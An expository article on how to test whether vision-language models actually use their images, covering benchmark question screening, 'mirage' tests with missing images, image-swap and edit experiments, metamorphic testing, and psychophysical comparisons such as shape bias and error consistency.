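Rasheed and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra scores 82.7% in counting. On the 131 counting questions in *HumanSightBench*, it scores 27.5% (36 questions), the best result of eight models. *HumanSightBench* scores more generously by allowing three tries, but this can't explain the lower score because extra tries can only raise it.

The most likely explanation is that, as the final step in building HumanSightBench, the team removed questions that models had already mastered. Suppose a model solves 830 out of 1,000 counting questions. If the team removes 765 of the solved questions, 65 solved and 170 unsolved questions remain, and the model's score falls from 83% to 28% even though it counts as well as before. The team didn't report how many questions it removed or what score counted as mastery, so the real size of this effect is unknown.

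One question in *HumanSightBench* requires counting the rings that have exactly the same colour as a marked one. The correct answer is 106, and four models gave answers ranging from 16 to 171. The benchmark's rules allow a person 60 seconds and flag questions that need extensive counting, so this question's inclusion is surprising.

Rasheed and colleagues also selected for difficulty by favouring benchmarks on which current systems could still improve. So neither 82.7% nor 27.5% is an estimate of how often GPT-6 Astra would miscount in ordinary photographs. A shop that wants to use the model to count stock needs to test it on a random sample of photographs of its own shelves.

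Selecting questions that models failed can also distort a ranking. Suppose two models each solve 80 out of 100 questions, and their failures are unrelated. If a team removes every question the first model solved, that model scores zero on the remaining 20, while the second solves about 16 of them. *HumanSightBench* doesn't identify the models used for screening, so some of the eight it ranks may have had this disadvantage. Publishing scores on the full set of questions as well would show whether the screening changed the ranking.

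### Where the errors arise

Patterns in a system's wrong answers offer some clues about why it fails. In ActiveVision's counting tasks, the models' answers rose more slowly than the true number, so they fell further behind in more crowded scenes. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a failure to scan the whole picture. But a model that always answered "eight" would also fall further behind as the true number grew, so guessing may account for part of the pattern.

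The difference-spotting tasks are more informative because they separate missed differences from false alarms. Without extra reasoning, GPT-5.5 flagged 27% of the panels that differed and 21% of those that didn't, so it could barely tell them apart. At medium reasoning effort and above, it flagged none. The extra reasoning made the model less likely to report a difference, and there is no sign that it improved detection.

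Chen and colleagues inferred causes from individual failures and from the reasoning that models wrote out. In one puzzle, three winding lines lead from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro Preview matched the cup to the apple core's bin and the apple core to the cup's, apparently because it switched lines at a crossing. Chen and colleagues attribute this and similar errors to models losing detail when they turn shapes into words.

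Chen and colleagues also built a set of 280 questions that image generators can answer by drawing on the picture. If words were the main obstacle, drawing a route should be easier than describing it. The best of the three generators they tested solved 18.3% of the questions, and none completed a maze. These results don't support their explanation, but they don't refute it either, because image generators are different models with their own weaknesses.

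For Humanity's Sixth Sense, Guo and colleagues classified failures on a much larger scale. They had Claude Opus 5, a language model, assign a main cause to each of 8,573 failed first tries by 24 models. It attributed 53% to errors of perception, such as misreading which way someone is facing, 41% to missing what the scene implied, and 5% to faulty reasoning from correct facts. The most common single causes were overlooking the decisive cue (21%) and misidentifying an object, a person or a person's role (20%).

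Claude Opus 5 assigned these causes from the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, which are often not enough to determine the cause. Asked who in a meeting was paying the least attention, GPT-6 Astra chose a man looking at the camera instead of a woman looking down. It may not have noticed where she was looking, which would be an error of perception, or it may have noticed and assumed she was reading her notes, which would be an error of inference. GPT-6 Astra's answers also averaged only 40 tokens (words or parts of words), which leaves little room for the steps where faulty reasoning would show, so the 5% may be too low.

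When at least five models failed the same question, Claude Opus 5 typically assigned the same cause to 80% of them. The models may well share weaknesses, but Claude Opus 5 also saw the same question and reference answer each time, which could have steered it towards the same label. Guo and colleagues checked that three models from different companies agreed on more than 95% of the marks for whether answers were right, but this check didn't cover the causes of wrong answers.

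Changing what the system can do provides better evidence. Guo and colleagues reran some of the questions with agents that could crop and enlarge the picture. Across four combinations of model and agent, failures fell from 944 to 759. Those labelled as overlooking the decisive cue fell from 154 to 110, while those labelled as mistaking overlap in the picture for alignment in space only fell from 102 to 101. Enlarging a flat picture can reveal a small detail but doesn't add depth, so the labels seem to reflect real differences between failures. They are still rough, however, and some agents also did far more reasoning, which may explain some of the improvement.

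An outside tester can try a similar experiment on a single error. One picture in *HumanSightBench* has a comic-style burst containing the letters "cirto". Four models read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on every try. *HumanSightBench* explains that the models gave the expected word instead of the letters on the page, but adds that such examples don't establish a cause. Printing the same letters in a plain box would test the explanation. If the models read "cirto" correctly, the burst was probably influencing them. If they still read "grito", they may be correcting the spelling or misreading the letters.

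### What accuracy leaves open

High accuracy on well-made questions is evidence of a capability. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% on Humanity's Sixth Sense but 6.6% when Guo and colleagues withheld the pictures and videos, so it can't have reached the higher score mainly by guessing from the questions. Repeating each question makes lucky guesses easier to spot. Without the pictures and videos, the model answered 67 of the 522 questions correctly at least once in three tries, but only four of them every time.

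A low score shows a gap in a specific system under specific settings. Claude Fable 5 solved 3 of ActiveVision's 85 problems by itself and 43 when it could write code. A buyer should therefore test the complete product with the tools it will have when deployed.

Neither score shows how the system reached its answers. *HumanSightBench* describes a case outside its own test set in which a model had to count how many 4G stations in one region had more than five reported faults. The model gave the correct number, three, but cited the wrong place in the table as evidence. It may have read the right cells and pointed to them badly, or it may have reached the number some other way. Changing one of the fault counts in the table and asking again would help show whether the answer depended on it.

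## Experiments that remove, swap or edit the image

A high score on questions about pictures is evidence of seeing only if the system scores lower when a tester takes the pictures away.

Early datasets for visual question answering, the task of answering written questions about images, contained questions that a system could answer without looking at the image. For example, it could answer "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) summarises the attempts to fix this. In 2017 Goyal and colleagues rebalanced a dataset so that the wording of the questions revealed less about the answers, and in 2018 Agrawal and colleagues built test sets in which the usual answers differed from those in the training data. More recent audits still found many questions in popular benchmarks that models could answer without the image.

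### Questions about pictures that nobody sent

In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues sent commercial models 200 questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories, with no pictures attached. One question asked what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". They used "mirage" to mean a confident description of an image that nobody had provided. GPT-5 checked every reply and counted it as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing picture or expressed uncertainty. On average across the categories, the models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time. The counting rule overcounts slightly, because it also includes confident replies with no visual detail.

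The replies were specific and often incompatible. Asked to name the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models' rates rose to between 90% and 100%. In the companies' own chat products, the models noticed the missing picture more often, but not when the text stated that there was one attachment.

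Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. Responses naming a disease outnumbered normal findings and refusals combined, and common diagnoses included heart attack and melanoma. The prompts claimed that an image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, which probably encouraged the model to name a disease. But the same situation can arise in a clinic if an image upload fails after the software has recorded it.

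### The mirage score

A mirage rate describes how a system behaves when the image is missing. The mirage score measures how much of a benchmark result survives without images:

mirage score = accuracy without the images / accuracy with the images

A model that gets 60% right without the images and 80% with them has a mirage score of 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. Asadi and colleagues calculated this score for four models on six benchmarks. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks towards the top.

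Some of that is luck, because guessing alone gives the 80% model a score of 0.25 / 0.80 = 0.31 on questions with four options and 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.63 on yes-or-no questions. VQA-RAD, one of the medical benchmarks, had only yes-or-no questions in this study, so its mirage score would have been high even if the wording had contained no clues to the answers.

In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) subtract the chance level from the accuracies without and with the image before dividing the first by the second. The example then becomes (0.60 − 0.25) / (0.80 − 0.25) = 0.64, and a model that does no better than chance without the image scores zero. This correction can change how much a benchmark appears to depend on its images. One small model had similar uncorrected scores of 0.83 on BLINK and 0.85 on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a mathematics benchmark with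 diagrams. The corrected scores were 0.27 and 0.66, so BLINK depends on its images far more than MathVerse does.

Asadi and colleagues state that for every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy gained by adding them, giving a mirage score above 0.5. Their counts from a later experiment don't fully support this. Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of 1,042 questions about microscope images correctly without the images (32.2%) and 68.8% with them, for a mirage score of 0.47. Its mirage score on a set of medical exam questions was 0.49. The figures may come from separate runs, but the claim looks too strong for that model.

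Other benchmarks depend more on their images. On *KMMMU* (2026), a set of Korean-language exam questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 45.15% with images and 20.43% without them, for a mirage score of 0.45. GPT-6 Astra's results on Humanity's Sixth Sense give a mirage score of only 0.12.

### How models score without looking

Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could answer questions about X-rays from text alone. They took Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with about 3 billion parameters that can't take images, and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On ReXVQA questions held back from training, it beat every commercial model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have already memorised the test questions.

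This comparison shows that the questions and answer options contain enough patterns to allow a top score without an X-ray, so a hospital can't treat a high score on this benchmark as evidence that a product reads X-rays. The comparison doesn't measure who reads X-rays better, because the radiologists hadn't studied 100,000 questions from the same source.

To find questions that models can answer without the image, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without saying so. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it scored lower in 23 subjects, higher in five and the same in two. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model has two ways of working, and that it exploits hidden patterns only when it behaves as if an image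 were there. One model and one wording are weak evidence for this. The added instruction also asked the model to give a reason for its answer, which could itself have affected accuracy. The results more firmly support the practical conclusion that a designer who screens questions only with a "guess" prompt will miss some that models can answer without the image.

### Cleaning a benchmark

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean for comparing models on an existing benchmark. The tester first runs every candidate model without the images, then removes each question that any of them answered correctly. Optionally, the tester also trains a text-only model on the benchmark's patterns and removes the questions it can answer. Finally, all the candidates answer the remaining questions with the images. Asadi and colleagues tried B-Clean, without the optional step, on three benchmarks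 and three models.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medical exams) | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks, while the other two models swapped places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. On the cleaned MMMU-Pro, only about five questions separate those two, so their new order could be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain why GPT-5.1 lost its eight-point lead.

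The share of questions B-Clean removes is a poor measure of how flawed a benchmark was, because the procedure also removes questions that a model got right by luck. If three models guess independently among four options, the chance that all of them miss a question is 0.75³, or about 42%. B-Clean would therefore remove about 58% of a benchmark whose wording gave no clues to the answers, compared with the 75% it removed from MMMU-Pro.

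The remaining questions are also unusual because every candidate model answered them wrongly without the image. A model that tends to keep the answer it would give without the image will do badly on them, even if it uses images well elsewhere. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, where random guessing among five options would score 20%. Asadi and colleagues advise against treating the cleaned scores as absolute or comparing them with the scores of a model that wasn't used in the cleaning.

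### Does the system use an image when it has one?

A system that answers correctly without the image may still use the image when it has one. A driver knows without looking that stop signs are red, but would still notice a blue one. Asadi and colleagues accept this and don't claim that models never use images. When an image is present, nobody can recognise a mirage from the output alone, so *Mirage Probes* (2026) looks for traces of it inside the network.

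A tester can check whether a model uses an image, without access to its internals, by swapping in the wrong one. *EngIntervene* (2026) reports results for five models that answered engineering questions with the right images, with no images, and with images from other questions of the same type. The models scored 3.7 to 20.0 points lower with the wrong images than with no images. A model that ignored its images would have scored the same in both conditions, so these models were using them, even though they could answer some of the questions from the text alone.

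Removing the image is uninformative when the text alone guarantees the right answer. *GroundBench* (2026), which tests whether models know what a person can do with an object's parts, includes a group of questions on which always giving the most common answer scores 100%. Models that use the images and models that ignore them would both get full marks on those questions, even with the images removed.

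Swap experiments also need careful scoring, because the drop in accuracy and the share of answers changed can move in opposite directions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) gave three versions of one model 400 medical questions, each shown in turn with the right image, a grey rectangle and a random image from the same benchmark. On VQA-RAD, swapping in the random image lowered the original model's accuracy by 9 points and changed 43% of its answers. In a version with further training on medical images, the swap lowered accuracy by 17 points but changed only 29% of answers.

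An unchanged answer after an image swap is weak evidence that the system ignored the picture, because a different picture can have the same correct answer. If half the scans in a set show a normal liver, a perfect reader asked "Is the liver normal?" would keep its answer after about half of all random swaps. This weakens Zafar and colleagues' interpretation of the drop in changed answers as a loss of dependence on the image. Their samples were also small. On one 100-question benchmark, a version of the model scored 9 points higher with the wrong images, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 21 points higher to 5 points lower.

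### Real, absent and wrong images in one test

In *Learning to Look*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine all three conditions in a benchmark called VisABench. It uses 10,752 short descriptions of objects in 1,500 photographs and asks whether the image contains the described object. The right answer is "yes" with the original photograph and "no" with no image or an image that belongs to another description. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers.

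| Model | Real image | No image | Wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.3 | 2.5 | 15.6 |
| The same after ordinary further training | 94.9 | 31.2 | 17.0 |
| The same after training that included locating the visible part of an image | 94.1 | 0.8 | 15.1 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 88.2 | 42.9 | 12.2 |

In the absent-image test, Gemma 4 reported seeing the object far more often than any version of Qwen3-VL, but it was the least likely of the four models to accept a wrong photograph. The absent-image test measures whether a system detects that the image is missing, while the wrong-image test measures whether it compares the image with the description. A buyer who ran only the absent-image test would have ranked Gemma 4 last on both abilities. Some of the "yes" answers to wrong photographs may be correct, since a description such as "man on the left" can fit more than one picture.

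Ordinary further training raised Qwen3-VL's rate of false claims from 2.5% to 31.2% but barely changed its answers to real images. A routine update could also raise a product's rate of false claims without affecting its accuracy, so the no-image test needs repeating after each update.

Outside testers can't reproduce the no-image condition exactly. Zhao and colleagues bypassed the part of the model that processes images and substituted a constant placeholder for its output, which requires access to the model's internals. Without that access, a tester can leave the image out or send a blank one, but a system may treat these differently from the placeholder. Zhao and colleagues add that noticing a missing image doesn't guarantee accurate answers about difficult real images.

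Developers can also train a system to pass the easier version of the test, which uses blank images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports training that reduced the mirage rate on blank and wrong images from 45–88% to 3–18% across ten base models. Mirages on blank images disappeared. The remaining mirages involved wrong images from the right field, such as another patient's scan, and the trained models also refused some valid images. A tester who sends such a system only blank images would see no mirages, so the test set should also include plausible wrong images.

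### Removing part of the image

Removing part of an image can show how much of it a correct answer needs. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, tested seven open models, mainly on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. A vision-language model turns a photograph into a few hundred or more image tokens, each a string of numbers. Deleting a random 75% of them lowered the accuracy of two models by only about 3%. Lan and colleagues note that each token may already contain information from its neighbours before any are deleted, so they also covered parts of the photographs.

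With the full photographs, the models scored between 94% and 98% on POPE. With three quarters of each photograph blacked out, they scored 76% to 81%, and without any image they fell to 50–57%, close to chance. The models therefore used the images, but the benchmark required little detail. The experiment had no human comparison. People can often recognise a kitchen from a quarter of a photograph and guess that it contains a sink, so these results don't establish that the models need less of the picture than people do.

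Lan and colleagues then targeted the object in the question. When they blacked out its exact outline, the models still answered that it was there in 67% to 94% of cases. The silhouette could explain some of these answers, because a blacked-out baseball glove still looks like a glove. When they covered the whole rectangle around the object, which also hides the silhouette, the range fell to 44–84%. Finally, they had an image generator replace the object with an unrelated one. Six models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases, although the right answer was always "no". The models seem to have based many of these answers on the rest of the scene, since a baseball player usually has a glove. An outsider can run this test on any product that accepts images.

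Lan and colleagues found that covering the object shifted the models' probabilities towards "no" even where the answer stayed "yes". When they also offered an "unknown" option, Qwen3-VL-32B chose it for 81% of pictures that were mostly noise but never when there was no picture, so a system's caution with bad images is weak evidence of what it will do with missing ones.

### Pictures that contradict what is usually true

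Other experiments alter a picture so that it conflicts with general knowledge, rather than with the rest of the scene as the swapped glove does. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Dang and colleagues added a leg to pictures of 91 animals and a stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo, and made similar changes to flags, chessboards and other familiar things. Five leading models of the time correctly answered every question about a sample of the unaltered pictures. On the altered pictures, they averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 75.70% of their answers matched what is usually true. They counted the legs correctly for 2.5% of five-legged mammals and 1% of three-legged birds.

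The perfect score on the unaltered pictures doesn't show that the models could count, because a model that recognises a dog can answer "four" from memory. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) address this by using small counts and comparing the models with people. They made 554 pairs of pictures, each with one normal picture and one showing an unusual number of ears, wheels or other parts, and offered four possible answers. Sixteen newer models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. The majority vote of 25 people per picture scored 98.9% and 97.5%, so individuals may have done somewhat worse.

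If the models were simply bad at counting, their mistakes should have been spread over the wrong options, with about a third matching the usual number, but 77% did. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones, below two smaller open models. Alzahrani and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning for the main comparison. Switching it on in four open models raised accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 points, but they didn't try it with Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Luna, the other commercial model.

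The models used the picture even when they made these mistakes. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question hardly changed the results, so the models must have recognised the parrot in the image before giving its usual number of legs. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted made the animal harder to recognise, and accuracy rose by 4.3 points. A system can therefore depend heavily on its input and still miss an important detail. The models gave the usual number more often when a part had been removed (about two thirds of pictures) than when parts had been added (22–36%). Overlooking a missing part is the worse error for a safety inspector, who is often looking for a missing bolt or guard rail.

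The size of the problem varies with the subject. On the edited pictures in *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 correctly answered 85.1% of industrial questions, 31.5% of medical questions and 15.1% of counting questions. Nearly all its counting errors matched the usual answer.

An unchanged answer can also mean that the edit was too small for the model to detect. To check for this, *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* pairs altered visual illusions with control pictures that contain the same change but not the pattern that causes the illusion. If a model detects that one line is longer in the control but not in the illusion, an inability to see a change of that size doesn't explain its error. The results suggest that unchanged answers have several causes, which differ between model families.

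### Changes that should and shouldn't matter

Ye and colleagues use edited images to build a test that a system can't pass without seeing them. In one of their diagrams, the lowest of eight labelled points is at (−1, −1), and in the edited version the same point is at (6, −1). The question for both is the x-coordinate of the lowest point, and a model gets credit only if it answers correctly both times. A system that always gives the same answer to the same text scores zero, so the score doesn't need correcting for chance, unlike the mirage score.

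They also used such pairs to distinguish needing images to answer questions from learning from images during training. They trained models on geometry problems with every diagram replaced by a grey rectangle, then tested them with real diagrams. The smaller models improved about half as much as models trained with the real diagrams, and the larger ones nearly four fifths as much. In the smaller models, most of that improvement vanished when the test diagrams were removed. A system's answers can therefore depend on the image even if its latest gains came from training without images.

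All these tests require someone to know the right answer. Metamorphic testing, which the software researcher T. Y. Chen first proposed for ordinary programs, avoids this by checking whether two answers are consistent. As *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the tester chooses a change to the input and a rule, called a metamorphic relation, for how that change should affect the output. If a system reports five fish in an image but three after a slight rotation, the tester knows, without counting the fish, that at least one answer is wrong.

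The rule can allow the answers to differ. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) gives the example of a program that searches medical images for lesions. Adding a separate region to the image may add detections but shouldn't remove existing ones. Researchers have also automated the search for violations. The method in *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) combines six changes, including rotation, scaling and lower resolution, and looks for a combination that alters the image as little as possible while changing the reported objects as much as possible.

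Because no one has to label the pictures, a tester can use thousands of photographs from the place where the system will work. If the photographs are independent and none produces a violation, the 3/*n* bound applies to the violation rate for that change. The bound doesn't measure accuracy, because a system that answers "stop sign" to everything would never violate a rule that the answer must stay the same. That system would fail if the tester painted the sign out, so a useful test set includes both changes that should alter the answer and changes that shouldn't.

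The tester also has to judge correctly which edits should leave the system's answer unchanged. Mirroring a photograph doesn't change the meaning of a stop sign, but it turns a "keep left" arrow into "keep right", so a system would be correct to change its answer for the arrow. Lowering the resolution is harmless only while the sign is still legible, and that limit depends on the person or system reading it.

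## Psychophysical experiments on cues and errors

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures perceptual limits, such as how much detail a sign can lose before people misread it. Experimenters change a stimulus in controlled steps and record the responses over many trials. When they also test a machine, they give it the same pictures and compare its answers with both people's answers and the correct ones. Whereas a benchmark only requires a count of errors, these experiments examine which pictures cause them, because a system that works the way people do should find the same pictures hard.

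### The same pictures for people and networks

Many later comparisons reuse the human data from *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021). The data cover 85,120 trials in which 90 people classified pictures altered in 17 ways. Twelve of these were degradations of varying strength, such as noise or reduced contrast, and the other five included sketches and silhouettes. Participants sat in a darkened room, 107 cm from a calibrated screen. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and chose one of 16 categories such as "chair" or "dog".

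Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues chose to run many trials on a few people rather than recruit far more people online, where they could not have controlled participants' screens, viewing distance or attention. They also showed the same pictures to several people. An earlier experiment had given each person different pictures, so it could compare people and networks only on average accuracy.

The short exposure and the noise limit feedback in the human visual system, which makes the comparison fairer to networks that process a picture in a single pass. Under these conditions, the human scores measure what people can recognise at a glance, so a network that matches them may not match an attentive driver.

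### Cue conflict and shape bias

People recognise most objects by their shape. By 2018, researchers disagreed about whether networks did too or relied on texture, meaning surface patterns such as fur. Networks did much worse than people on silhouettes, which have no texture, but this doesn't settle the question because networks also tend to do badly on any kind of picture that was missing from their training.

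Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, avoided this problem with cue-conflict images, in which shape and texture point to different categories. They made these images with a program that repaints one picture with the texture of another while roughly preserving the outlines. One image had the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 assigned a probability of 71.1% to "tabby cat" for the original cat photograph and 63.9% to "Indian elephant" for the repainted one.

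They made 1,280 such images from photographs and textures that all four of the networks in the study had classified correctly, so the networks could recognise both ingredients. The instructions told human participants that there was no right or wrong answer. The resulting measure is the shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a system sees 200 images and gives the shape category for 90, the texture category for 30 and some other category for 80. Its shape bias is 90 / (90 + 30), or 75%. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, and the four networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%.

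The measure ignores the 80 answers that matched neither cue. A system could therefore get a high shape bias by recognising a few shapes and answering nonsense the rest of the time. A tester should also report the share of ignored answers.

The networks had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in which texture is a strong cue to the category. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels still included the right category in its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a cue. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, so the same design could learn to use either texture or shape.

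A more human-like shape bias doesn't make a network human-like in other respects. In the 2021 study, networks trained on adversarial examples had a stronger shape bias than nearly all the others, and the bias grew with the strength of this training. But the same training made them more vulnerable to random degradations, and rotating the pictures by 90 degrees cut the networks' accuracy by 50%.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

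Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the cue-conflict tests favoured texture for networks and shape for people. The repainting carried over colour and small pieces of outline along with the texture. It also covered the background, so the texture cue took up more of the picture than the shape cue. The human participants answered by clicking icons that showed each category's outline, which may have nudged them towards shape.

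Burgert and colleagues also distinguish preferring a cue from relying on it. A system may follow the more conspicuous cue when two conflict and still do well when that cue is missing. To measure reliance, they weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs and recorded how much accuracy remained. Twenty people took part, choosing from written category names instead of icons. To disrupt shape, the researchers cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using 9 large pieces to disrupt the overall shape and 36 small ones to disrupt the shapes of parts. They weakened texture with a smoothing filter and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

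| Observer | 9 pieces shuffled | 36 pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP (trained to match pictures with captions) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Shuffling small pieces of an image preserves its texture, so a network that relied on texture alone should have stayed accurate, but the basic ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy. This is good evidence that it needed local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel.

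The evidence that it didn't need texture is weaker. Burgert and colleagues found that a nearly identical smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling 36 pieces left only about 18% of the shape, so the columns don't compare equal amounts of damage. The basic ResNet-50 also lost about 20% of its accuracy under smoothing, while people lost only 2%. The paper's title makes a claim about which cue matters most to a network, but its data are still consistent with this network depending on texture more than people do. However, the network lost more accuracy than people under every alteration, so it may simply be more fragile.

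The challenge does not overturn the original observation that, on the conflict images, the networks of 2018 mostly followed texture and people mostly followed shape. But the idea that networks of this design have a fixed preference for texture no longer holds. The 2018 experiment with repainted training pictures had already provided evidence against it, and in the new experiment modern training more than doubled the share of accuracy that ResNet-50 kept after the finest shuffling. Some of that improvement may come from practice, because modern training can include alterations that resemble shuffling.

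Which cue matters most also depends on the kind of image. Networks trained on medical images lost more performance than the others when colour was removed, and those trained on aerial and satellite images lost more when texture was smoothed. A hospital therefore can't infer which cues its slide reader uses from results on everyday photographs. It could run the suppression test on its own slides, since the test requires only the slide reader's final answers.

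### Error consistency

Comparing errors, unlike running cue experiments, doesn't require a guess about which cue matters. In *Beyond accuracy: quantifying trial-by-trial behaviour of CNNs and humans*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) proposed measuring error consistency, based on a statistic that psychologists have long used to compare raters. The measure corrects for chance agreement, because two accurate observers will both be right about most pictures even if they have nothing else in common.

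Two observers agree in outcome on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two observers are each right on 80 of 100 pictures, and on 84 pictures they are either both right or both wrong. The agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Both observers are wrong on 12 pictures, compared with about four if their errors were unrelated. A κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pictures, 0 means that they agree as often as chance would produce, and negative values mean that they agree less often.

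The measure, κ, ignores what the wrong answers were. If a person mistakes the silhouette of a bear for a dog and a model calls it an oven, κ counts this as agreement. A high κ shows that two observers find the same pictures hard, which is necessary but not sufficient to conclude that they work in the same way.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared people with 16 networks trained on ImageNet. People agreed with one another well beyond chance, and the networks agreed with one another even more. Agreement between people and networks was close to chance (κ near zero) for cue-conflict images and line drawings.

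### What κ can and can't measure

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, explain κ more intuitively using a hypothetical second observer who copies the first one's outcome, right or wrong, on a certain share of pictures and is otherwise right or wrong independently. If both observers have the same accuracy, κ equals the share copied. In the example, κ is 0.5, so the second observer copies the outcome on 50 of the 100 pictures, which gives 50 agreements. On the other 50, the observers agree by chance 68% of the time, which adds 34 agreements for a total of 84.

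A difference in accuracy limits how high κ can be. Suppose a person is right on 70% of pictures and a model on 90%. Even if the person also misses every picture the model misses, they disagree on 20%. The expected agreement is 0.66, so κ can't exceed (0.80 − 0.66) / 0.34, or about 0.41. A low κ can therefore mean that the model is better at the task, so testers should always report κ with both accuracies.

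κ also becomes unreliable as accuracy approaches 100%, because there are hardly any errors left to compare. Suppose two observers each miss one picture in 100. If they miss the same one, κ is 1, and if they miss different ones, it is about −0.01, so the whole result depends on a single picture. If one observer makes no errors, κ is 0 whatever the other does, and if neither makes any, the formula divides zero by zero.

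A machine that reads road signs and a careful driver will both be right about nearly every ordinary photograph, so a tester who wants to compare them has to make the pictures harder, for instance by degrading them. The result then describes how the two fail on hard pictures. Klein and colleagues recommend aiming for an accuracy of about 75%, and no more than 90%.

They also recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, many more than some studies have used. To estimate the uncertainty in κ, a tester can draw a new set of the same size at random from the tested pictures, allowing repeats, then recalculate κ and repeat the process thousands of times to see how much it varies. For the example with 100 pictures, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.7. In Klein and colleagues' simulations, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, roughly as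 large as the reported difference between people and machines.

Klein and colleagues applied this method to the 2021 data, which cover 52 models. People were still more consistent with one another than with the models, so the gap between people and machines is probably real. But every model's confidence interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking, so the data don't show whether, for example, the tenth model is better than the eleventh. The broad order was fairly stable, and the top of the ranking can be distinguished from the bottom. On average, about 94% of pairs of models kept their relative positions when the analysis was repeated on resampled pictures. (The paper gives 88%, but by its own definition the rank correlation of 0.88 corresponds to 94%.)

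On Brain-Score, the benchmark that Bowers and colleagues criticise, one model came out ahead on error consistency, but the uncertainty intervals were wide enough that any of the other nine in the top ten could have been second. The intervals are themselves estimates, because the benchmark hadn't stored the models' answers to individual pictures. Developers who publish only a total score make this kind of check impossible.

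### Distortions that models haven't practised on

Older robustness tests add noise or blur to photographs. Models trained on billions of web pictures have already seen plenty of blur, so a good score may reflect that exposure. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six distortions that are unlikely to occur even in collections that large. One rebuilds the photograph from small, unrelated pictures with matching colours, and another scatters stickers over it. They tested 58 models on more than 130,000 images and collected 11,400 trials from 19 people, who could look at each picture for 2.5 seconds.

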